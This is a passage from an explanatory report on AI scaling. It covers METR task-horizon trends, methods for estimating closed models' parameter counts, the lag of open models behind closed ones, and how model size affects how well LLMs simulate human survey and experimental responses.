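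By this measure progress has been rapid. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days when it expanded its set of tasks in January. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold per year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days. It lists horizons of 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that capabilities were still rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

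The uncertainty is already large at 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, so comparing the two models reveals little about the exact speed of recent growth. The estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

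The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that affects all tasks equally would not change the growth rate. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR used stronger professionals to test its hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

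A steady doubling time also doesn't mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in horizons required little added ability, but growth from 5 hours upwards required more because difficulty rises steadily with time in that range.

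### Where real work departs from the formula

METR's results can also be used to test the assumption that steps are independent. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if every step carried the same small risk of failure, it should succeed about half the time on each task of roughly that length. Instead, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore seem to come from something specific that the model can't do. Greater accuracy on routine steps would not help with those tasks, but one new skill might make several of them possible.

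The assumption that mistakes are final is also wrong for much real work. A programmer, for example, can run the code, see an error message and try again. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, it can complete tasks of about 693 steps, rather than 69, half the time. Catching mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. Short benchmarks rarely measure this skill, which is another reason, besides the formula, to think they miss part of what better models offer.

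Long horizons on METR's tasks don't carry over directly to ordinary jobs. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's scale with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts other benchmark scores into hours. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models directly on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

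The value of a longer task horizon depends on how people use the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One must check the code every few hours anyway, so a better model can only bring accuracy within each interval closer to 100%, and this engineer does get the diminishing returns that short tests show. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and continues to benefit as horizons grow.

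### Why growth over time says little about size

METR's chart plots time horizons against release dates, so it mixes any effect of size with the effects of changes in training data and post-training. Newer models may also write far more reasoning before they act, and METR chooses the software that gives each model its tools.

The estimated compute needed to halve errors suggests that scale alone can't explain the trend. If doubling the horizon took 90 times the training compute, a seven-month doubling time would require compute to grow 90-fold every seven months. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew about 70-fold over nearly three years. The 90-fold estimate assumes a simplified relationship between loss and errors, but scale alone could explain the trend only if that estimate were far too high.

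Reasoning seems to explain much of the rest. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measured how well models answer questions from 43 benchmarks without writing out any steps. GPT-5.5 reached 50% success on questions that take people about three minutes, and the length of questions that models can answer at this rate has doubled only about once a year since 2019. These questions differ from METR's software tasks, so the gap between minutes here and hours on METR's tasks isn't an exact measure of the effect of reasoning. The slower growth is probably closer to what larger models and better pretraining provide by themselves, although it doesn't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more data.

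The faster growth since 2024 also covers a narrower range of subjects than the chart may suggest. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted these subjects, where reinforcement learning can use automatic checks. Progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

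## Comparing open models with closed frontier models

Charts of model size often place an 8B model, a 70B model and a closed frontier model on one horizontal axis. Unlike the other two, the closed model usually has no published size, so whoever draws the chart has to guess where to put it, and that guess can determine whether returns appear to diminish.

If an 8B model scores 60% on a test, a 70B model 70% and a frontier model 76%, the step from 8B to 70B adds 10.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The table shows the same measure for the step from 70B to the frontier model, using three sizes that people have proposed for various frontier models.

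| Assumed size of the frontier model | Multiple of 70B | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 2.9 | 13.2 points |
| 1.8 trillion | 26 | 4.3 points |
| 4.7 trillion | 67 | 3.3 points |

The same three scores show rising returns under the first assumption and sharply falling returns under the other two. Knowing the correct size would show whether returns rise or fall, although the models would still differ in data, post-training and thinking time.

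### Estimating size from price and speed

Models with more active parameters are slower and more expensive to run on the same chips. Writing for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) therefore estimated the sizes of closed models from their prices and speeds in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which produced at most about 55 tokens per second. GPT-4o cost $10 and ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second.

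Erdil then modeled how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o's price and speed were consistent with a model of roughly 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size. The price of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $15 per million output tokens, and its speed of about 60 tokens per second suggested around 400 billion parameters.

These figures are rough. Erdil said the GPT-4o estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows its profit margin. The estimate also starts from 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, a widely repeated number that OpenAI has never confirmed. The direction of the change is more certain than the sizes, since both the price and the speed changed a lot.

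If Erdil is right, frontier models shrank by close to a factor of ten between early 2023 and late 2024 while their scores rose. A chart that assumed each new frontier model was larger than the last would have reversed their order by size. Erdil attributes the shrinkage mainly to the cost of serving many users, which favors small models trained for longer, and to distillation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models, so the size of those models may have contributed to their scores.

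Erdil didn't expect the shrinkage to last and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

### Estimating size from rare facts

A second method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, without using prices. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the amount of knowledge a model can store grows in proportion to its parameter count, so a model that knows more than a 100B model could store must have more than 100B parameters. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, built a test on this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026.

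Li assembled 1,400 questions that a model can answer only from memory. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a harder one asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded (1940). Many of the hardest name a little-known computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

The questions were sorted into seven tiers of 200, based on which of six increasingly capable models answered them correctly. The models ranged from a 0.5B Qwen model to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third tier, for example, held questions that the 7B model missed and the 32B model answered correctly, and the seventh held questions that all six missed. In the first version of the test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model's score, A, was the average of its seven tier scores.

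Li then fitted a line to the scores of 89 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.147 · log₁₀(N) + 0.132

N is the total number of parameters in billions, so each tenfold increase adds 14.7 points. Turning the formula around gives an estimate for a closed model:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

Li estimates from a score of about 0.718 that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. The exponent makes this estimate very sensitive to small errors. If the true score were 5 points lower, the estimate would fall to about 4.4 trillion. The 9.7 trillion estimate is also six times the size of the largest model on the fitted line.

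The figure spread quickly on social media. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran Li's code and found two serious problems. The first was that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although Li's paper stated that scores could fall below zero. This helped small models most, because they often guess and get the answer wrong. Without the floor, models under 1B parameters averaged about −0.39 instead of 0.05, while models over 500B fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The fitted line became almost twice as steep, so a high score corresponded to a smaller model.

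The other problem was that some questions were faulty. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion.

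Li replied with estimates under other scoring choices, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for GPT-5.5, and wrote that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and uses 93 open models.

| Version | Wrong answers | GPT-5.5 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1, tier scores floored at zero | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29.0 trillion |
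| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1, no floor | 1.5 trillion | 0.3 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 0 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The middle row is no more reliable as an estimate of size than the others, and Benjamin and Lawrence present it as proof that the method is fragile. For Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, the first version gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected version gave 680 billion.

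Behavior unrelated to size also affects the parameter estimates. The revised scoring puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a difference Li attributes to the newer model refusing more questions. Turning on thinking raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 17.3 points, equivalent to a twelvefold increase in size on the revised line, although the model's parameters were the same.

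### What survives of the rare-facts test

The relationship between size and recall holds up much better than the estimates for closed models. In the revised version, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points across open models, with no slowdown up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Some of that regularity comes from the test's design, because Li used ever larger models to sort questions into difficulty tiers and weighted the tiers equally. Scores on a test of mostly well-known facts would flatten sooner, as TriviaQA scores did between DeepSeek's two V4 models. Still, the larger open models clearly recall more of the obscure facts.

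Total parameters also predict recall in mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do. Benjamin and Lawrence think this difference is partly a statistical artifact, because the models' active parameter counts fall within a narrow range. But their other comparisons indicated that a mixture-of-experts model with 600B total parameters recalls facts about as well as a dense model of that size.

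Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models recalled rare facts no better than older ones of the same size, which is the most useful result for judging the effect of scale. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis on an earlier set of 96 models, controlling for developer, model family and scoring method, and found the same result in every check.

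This seems to contradict *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which holds that capability per parameter keeps rising. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A 4B model that performs like an 8B reference model therefore has a density of 2. Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, performance that takes 70B parameters today would take 8B in about ten months. Tsinghua University, where the law's proponents work, attributes the gains to better architectures, training algorithms and data.

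Li also estimated how fast scores on several tests rise when size is held constant.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at constant size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| Li's rare facts | 100 | 0.13 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points |

If the densing law applied to rare facts, Li would have found a gain of 1.29 points per month. The measured gain was 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Developers supplied the scores on the other tests and chose which ones to publish, and the SimpleQA result is based on only ten models. But the contrast between reasoning and recall is large, and it matches the pattern within the Gemma family.

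Li calls this a falsification of the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence reasonably disagree, because the law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts. They doubt the law for other reasons, including that it counts parameters but ignores training compute. Some of the rise in density may reflect developers using more compute to train small models.

Small models have improved over time, though the exact rate is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model able to run on a MacBook Pro went from 10 to 47 on a combined index of benchmarks in 24 months. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rise for 13B models on competition mathematics. Comparing last year's 70B model with this year's frontier model therefore overstates the effect of size, because part of the gap comes from progress that small models have also made.

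### Very large training runs in 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. The company gave it more pretraining but did not train it to write out its reasoning. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) gives no parameter count, and the multi-trillion figures that circulate are rumors. It compares the model with GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. The last row of the comparison, SWE-bench Verified, tests models on fixing bugs in real software.

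| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Multilingual MMLU | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

Many people saw the release of GPT-4.5 as a disappointment. Axios wrote in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, drew the opposite conclusion in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* (2025).

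The two sides judged GPT-4.5 by different standards. It beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table and cut the share of questions missed by 38% on GPQA and 39% on SimpleQA, so it is hard to say that progress had plateaued. But o3-mini was far ahead in mathematics and coding, and OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run that it might not keep offering it to software developers. For most uses, it was poor value for money. Outsiders can't check whether it also fell short of a scaling law, because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor a forecast.

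Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives the size of Llama 4 Behemoth as nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and reports that the unfinished model beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. A month later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Because the weights are not public, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the problem was the model's size, its data or its post-training. The delay is weak evidence against scaling, though it shows that a very large training run can fail to produce a usable model.

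### The larger models of 2026

The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes capability gains above the company's earlier trend. On an internal test of how much a model can speed up code for training a language model, the average speedup rose from 34-fold with Claude Opus 4.6 to 52-fold with Mythos Preview. On another internal test, building a compiler, the pass rate rose from 66% to 77%.

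Anthropic attributes the faster progress to factors other than AI speeding up its research. That could mean a bigger pretraining run, but it could also mean better data or more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Mythos, so any parameter count is a rumor or an estimate. The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate for its successor, Claude Mythos 5. Li's revised method gives 3.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as another configuration of the same model.

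Kimi K3 is more informative because Moonshot AI has published its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times that of Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, so a model larger than Behemoth can be competitive. But K3's results don't isolate the effect of size either. Moonshot AI says changes in architecture, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 in its use of compute, and it also trained K3 extensively by reinforcement learning.

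### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time

The GPT-4.5 table suggests that more pretraining helped most with remembering facts, where o3-mini did very badly, and that training to reason helped most with contest mathematics. The table can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of thinking time, since o3-mini had both and GPT-4.5 had neither in the same form.

Some models let users turn thinking on and off, and comparing the two settings isolates the effect of thinking time better. Li made 30 of these comparisons on rare facts. Thinking raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, lowered them in some pairs and made no difference on the most obscure questions. OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions, which spend longer on each answer, scored about one point higher than the ordinary versions in three of four cases. Thinking seems to help a model retrieve facts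 it stored only weakly, but it can't supply facts the model never stored. The benefit is far larger on tasks with many steps, as in the running-sum experiment with DeepSeek's two models.

The fastest recent progress has been on the ARC-AGI tests, which are meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions.

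| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best frontier models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

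The early scores come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The later ones come from *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both Mowshowitz, 2026).

Size alone can't explain why ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost nothing to over 70% in eight months. By Erdil's figures, frontier models grew about tenfold in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and at that pace they would not even double in eight months. Astra also scored 30 points higher on the test with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, though the model itself was the same. The developers have not disclosed how much of the remaining gain came from reinforcement learning, longer thinking or better pretraining data.

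Pretraining still matters for reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. That ability has been growing more slowly than performance on long software tasks. The result supports continued investment in pretraining, but it doesn't show what extra parameters contribute, because pretraining also improves through data and methods.

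### How far open models lag behind

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured in months. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each period. In the period of reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current period of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each period.

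Three periods are too few to establish a trend, and the analysts chose both the models and the tests. The measure also uses the first closed model of each period as its target, although closed developers release better ones in the meantime. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the analysts' own combined index, yet Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable for their daily work. One reason they give is that developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

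*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and the best American open model was six months behind. The lag was longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). In a multi-step attack scenario described in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

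The lag of open models also varies with how much a task depends on stored knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The model beats two versions of GPT-5.6 on a test of banking tasks but recalls fewer facts than any of the three closed models in the comparison. It is also well behind on research-level physics, which takes a good deal of reasoning, so missing facts probably don't explain the whole lag.

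The number of months by which open models lag closed ones therefore can't be assumed to result from their smaller size. If Li's revised estimates are roughly right, Kimi K3 is within a factor of two of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in size. Its remaining deficit in cybersecurity would then be due more to training than to parameter count.

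## Whether larger models predict people's opinions and behaviour better

The tests in earlier sections score a model on whether it finds the right answer. But social scientists often want a language model to forecast how a real group of people would answer, including how much they would disagree. A model can get better at finding right answers without getting better at these forecasts, so the benefits of size must be measured separately for each.

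### Answering correctly and matching people

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) measured common sense by comparing models with people instead of with an answer key. For example, 12 of the 21 people (57%) who rated the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. A conventional benchmark would record "agree" as the correct answer. The table shows three invented models, each predicting what share of people agree.

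| Model | Predicted share who agree | Majority answer | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | right | 0.43 |
| B | 60% | right | 0.03 |
| C | 45% | wrong | 0.12 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares for each answer. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap. An accuracy test would give A and B full marks and C none, but C describes the group much better than A does. Researchers use the term "simulation fidelity" for how closely a model's predicted distribution of answers matches that of a real group.

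### Predicting surveys, experiments and later life

The most thorough study of how fidelity changes with scale is *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026). It covers 85 models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. All had the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of web text, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs.

The models had three tasks. The first used World Values Survey data from 17 countries and territories. Each prompt described a kind of person by region, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity and type of settlement, followed by a survey question, such as how important family is. The model had to predict what share of people fitting that description chose each answer.

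The second task used Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. In one experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses among four options that give different numbers of points, and the model predicts the next choice. The third task used Americans' Changing Lives, a survey of the same people, repeated six times between 1986 and 2019. The model receives a person's earlier answers, for example on how often they attend religious services, and predicts one of that person's answers from 2019.

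Loss fell steadily as compute increased on all three tasks. The fitted trend explained 85% of the variation in loss (r²) on the values survey, 97% on the experiments and 88% on the long-running study. This is good evidence that models learn to predict people from ordinary web text, without any special training. But a high r² means only that the points lie close to the line, which can still be shallow. The researchers also fitted each trend to only the best model at each compute budget, so the fits use far fewer than 85 points. The largest budget is about a seven-thousandth of the compute Meta used to train its 8B Llama 3 model.

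To connect these small models to useful ones, Ziems and colleagues used the two-stage forecasting method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. They fitted the second stage to 35 open base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only one of these, Llama 2 from 2023, has 70 billion, and the newest are from 2024.

The researchers also combined the open models' scores on standard benchmarks into one measure of general ability. It explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian survey answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. They suspected that the difference came from the training text, so they counted the names of large cities in a sample of a billion tokens. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times and Burmese ones 761 times. In regions whose cities were mentioned more often, general ability tended to be more closely linked to how well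 models predicted survey answers.

Ziems and colleagues conclude that the current approach to scaling will serve underrepresented populations badly. Their own results are a little more hopeful, since loss on the Myanmar questions fell steadily with compute in the controlled models, with an r² of 0.9. But benchmark scores don't predict fidelity for Myanmar, which is a reason not to rely on them when choosing a model to simulate Burmese opinion.

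### Extending the trends to larger models

On the values survey, loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures the distance between two distributions and is 0 for a perfect match. The best of the 35 open models averaged a divergence of 0.48 on the Myanmar questions. The slope for the controlled models was −0.25, from which Ziems and colleagues estimate that divergence would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute.

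That figure is 10 raised to the power 0.48/0.25, which assumes that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the divergence by a fixed 0.25. But the same paper's scaling law is a power law, in which each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by a fixed fraction. If −0.25 is the exponent of that law, the forecast changes a lot.

| Compute relative to the best open model | Divergence, fixed drop of 0.25 | Divergence, power law with exponent −0.25 |
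|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | −0.27 | 0.09 |

Under the power law, a third of the divergence remains at 83 times the compute, and it never reaches zero. Under the fixed drop, the divergence would become negative beyond 83 times the compute, which is impossible, so the decline would have to slow before then. Both versions also take their slope from very small models and apply it to much larger ones trained on different data. The estimate therefore supports further improvement for Myanmar, but not a near-perfect match within a 100-fold increase in compute.

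Progress on Americans' Changing Lives looks much slower. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another 5 points would take over 1,000 times the compute. Training Yi on 3.6 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs by the rule of six, so a thousand times as much would be about 19 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. A few developers might be able to afford that, but it would be very expensive for a 5-point gain.

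The researchers also put an upper limit of 77% on accuracy in this task, but this figure is less reliable. It is the accuracy that their straight line relating loss to accuracy gives at a loss of zero. A model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%, and the line must curve upward before that point. The real limit depends on how predictable people's lives are, which nobody knows.

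### Experiments where scale may not help

For at least a third of the psychology experiments, Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve accuracy. In one of these, people had to discover that the rewards of different options were related, and the controlled models did not improve with more compute. In seven others, a model's loss predicted its accuracy poorly (r² below 0.3).

Models predicted people's choices well when each option's rewards were independent and stayed the same throughout. They did worse when people had to apply what they had learned in one task to another, when participants differed in important ways, or when the experiment measured attitudes to risk, which can vary from day to day even in the same person.

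In five of the seven experiments with a poor link between loss and accuracy, loss fell fairly steadily as compute grew. Accuracy counts only a model's top guess, while loss also improves when a model gives a 40% probability to a choice that 40% of people make. A lower loss is therefore useful for simulating varied behavior, even if accuracy stays flat. The claim that scale won't help in a third of the experiments is stronger for accuracy than for how closely models match the range of people's choices.

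The trends might also have been weak only because small models can't pick up a task from the text of a prompt. To check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B and Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B on Psych-101, then looked at five of the experiments with the weakest trends. After fine-tuning, the largest model clearly beat the smallest on only one of the five, which relates people's patience to how they explore unfamiliar options.

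With the same fine-tuning, larger models did clearly better on two experiments that the researchers included as controls, so the training method probably worked. But scores on one of the four experiments were so erratic that the researchers drew no conclusions from them. Because the range of sizes ended at 8B, the results also provide little evidence about 70B or 400B models. Even the experiment with no trend among the controlled models showed some improvement among the 35 open models, where general ability explained 36% of the variation in loss.

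### Released models on SimBench

Larger models appear in Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, which tests 45 of them on 20 sets of human data, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality questionnaires. The participants came from more than 130 countries. A model's score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

TVD is total variation distance, P is the real distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U is an even split among the options. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and a model scores 0 if it does no better than assuming an even split. The denominator is tiny when people are evenly split, so the researchers replace it with its average across the whole dataset.

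The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on choices in risky or moral situations. When predicting conspiracy beliefs or which jokes people find funny, they often did worse than a guess of an even split would have. They also did worse when simulating a specific group, especially one defined by religious practice.

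Hu and colleagues report that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of model size, and they take this to imply diminishing returns from scale. With such a trend, the gain per added parameter does shrink. Ziems and colleagues describe the same results as a log-linear trend in smaller models with diminishing returns in larger ones, which would mean that the gain per tenfold increase in size also shrinks. The scores show this happening in some model families.

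| Family | Step | Gain in score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 8B to 70B | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| | 70B to 405B | 11.8 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5, post-trained | 7B to 14B | 14.4 | 47.8 |
| | 14B to 32B | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| | 32B to 72B | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3, post-trained | 4B to 12B | 20.5 | 43.0 |
| | 12B to 27B | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 7B to 14B | 3.2 | 10.5 |
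| | 14B to 72B | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 8B to 70B | −2.9 | −3.1 |

Gains slow sharply after 14B parameters in Qwen2.5 and stop after 12B in Gemma 3. But in the Llama family, the only one that extends beyond 72B, the post-trained models gain almost as much per tenfold increase in size above 70B as below it. The results therefore suggest that base models gain little above 14B, but they don't support a general slowdown at large sizes.

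The drop for the Llama base models may not be real, because the researchers stored the 70B model's parameters at 4-bit precision and the 8B model's at 8-bit to save memory. In a separate check on a post-trained 8B model, going from 16-bit to 4-bit precision increased the distance from people's answers by 0.01, or about 3 points of score, which is as large as the drop.

More thinking time made almost no difference to scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering, and OpenAI's o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Asking models to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation is a poor model of people who answer quickly and by rule of thumb. Reasoning also helped little with humor and sarcasm on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. All these models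 date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer reasoning models.

SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, but only at 0.48 with scores on contest mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that simulation depends more on broad knowledge than on specialized reasoning. This is plausible, and Ziems and colleagues also found that fidelity was more closely related to knowledge than to programming. However, the correlations cover only eight models. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.3 to 0.9 for mathematics, so the difference between the two correlations is uncertain.

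### How post-training can help and harm fidelity

In pretraining, a model learns to give some probability to everything that people might write next. Post-training usually rewards it for the one answer that raters prefer. This should improve its predictions when nearly everyone agrees and worsen them when people are divided, because a model trained to favour one answer will understate how many people would give another.

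In SimBench, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people are evenly split. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a two-option question. On more divided questions, post-training lowered scores.

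The researchers estimated that post-training lowered models' scores by 1.7 points by making their predictions less varied, but raised them by 6.5 points in other ways, for a net gain of 4.7 points. The 6.5-point gain probably came from models getting better at following instructions and taking on the role described in the prompt. This explains why post-trained models can be the best simulators even though post-training makes predictions less accurate on questions that divide people.

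The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. Base models tend to spread their probability widely, and a spread-out prediction scores well on a question that divides people, whether or not the model has learned anything about them. The researchers also used different methods for the two kinds of model. They read the probability of each answer option from base models, but prompted post-trained models to state what percentage of the group would choose it. When they read the probabilities of post-trained models directly, the scores were much lower and often far below zero. Some of the apparent benefit of post-training may therefore come from the better method of getting predictions.

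### Common sense as agreement with people

The method of questioning also matters for the study by Nguyen and colleagues. They used 4,407 everyday statements that 2,046 Americans had rated, and asked 35 models the same two questions, whether they agreed with the statement and whether most other people would. A model's score combines how often it agreed with the majority and how often it correctly predicted the majority's view. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, disagreed with a saying about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it.

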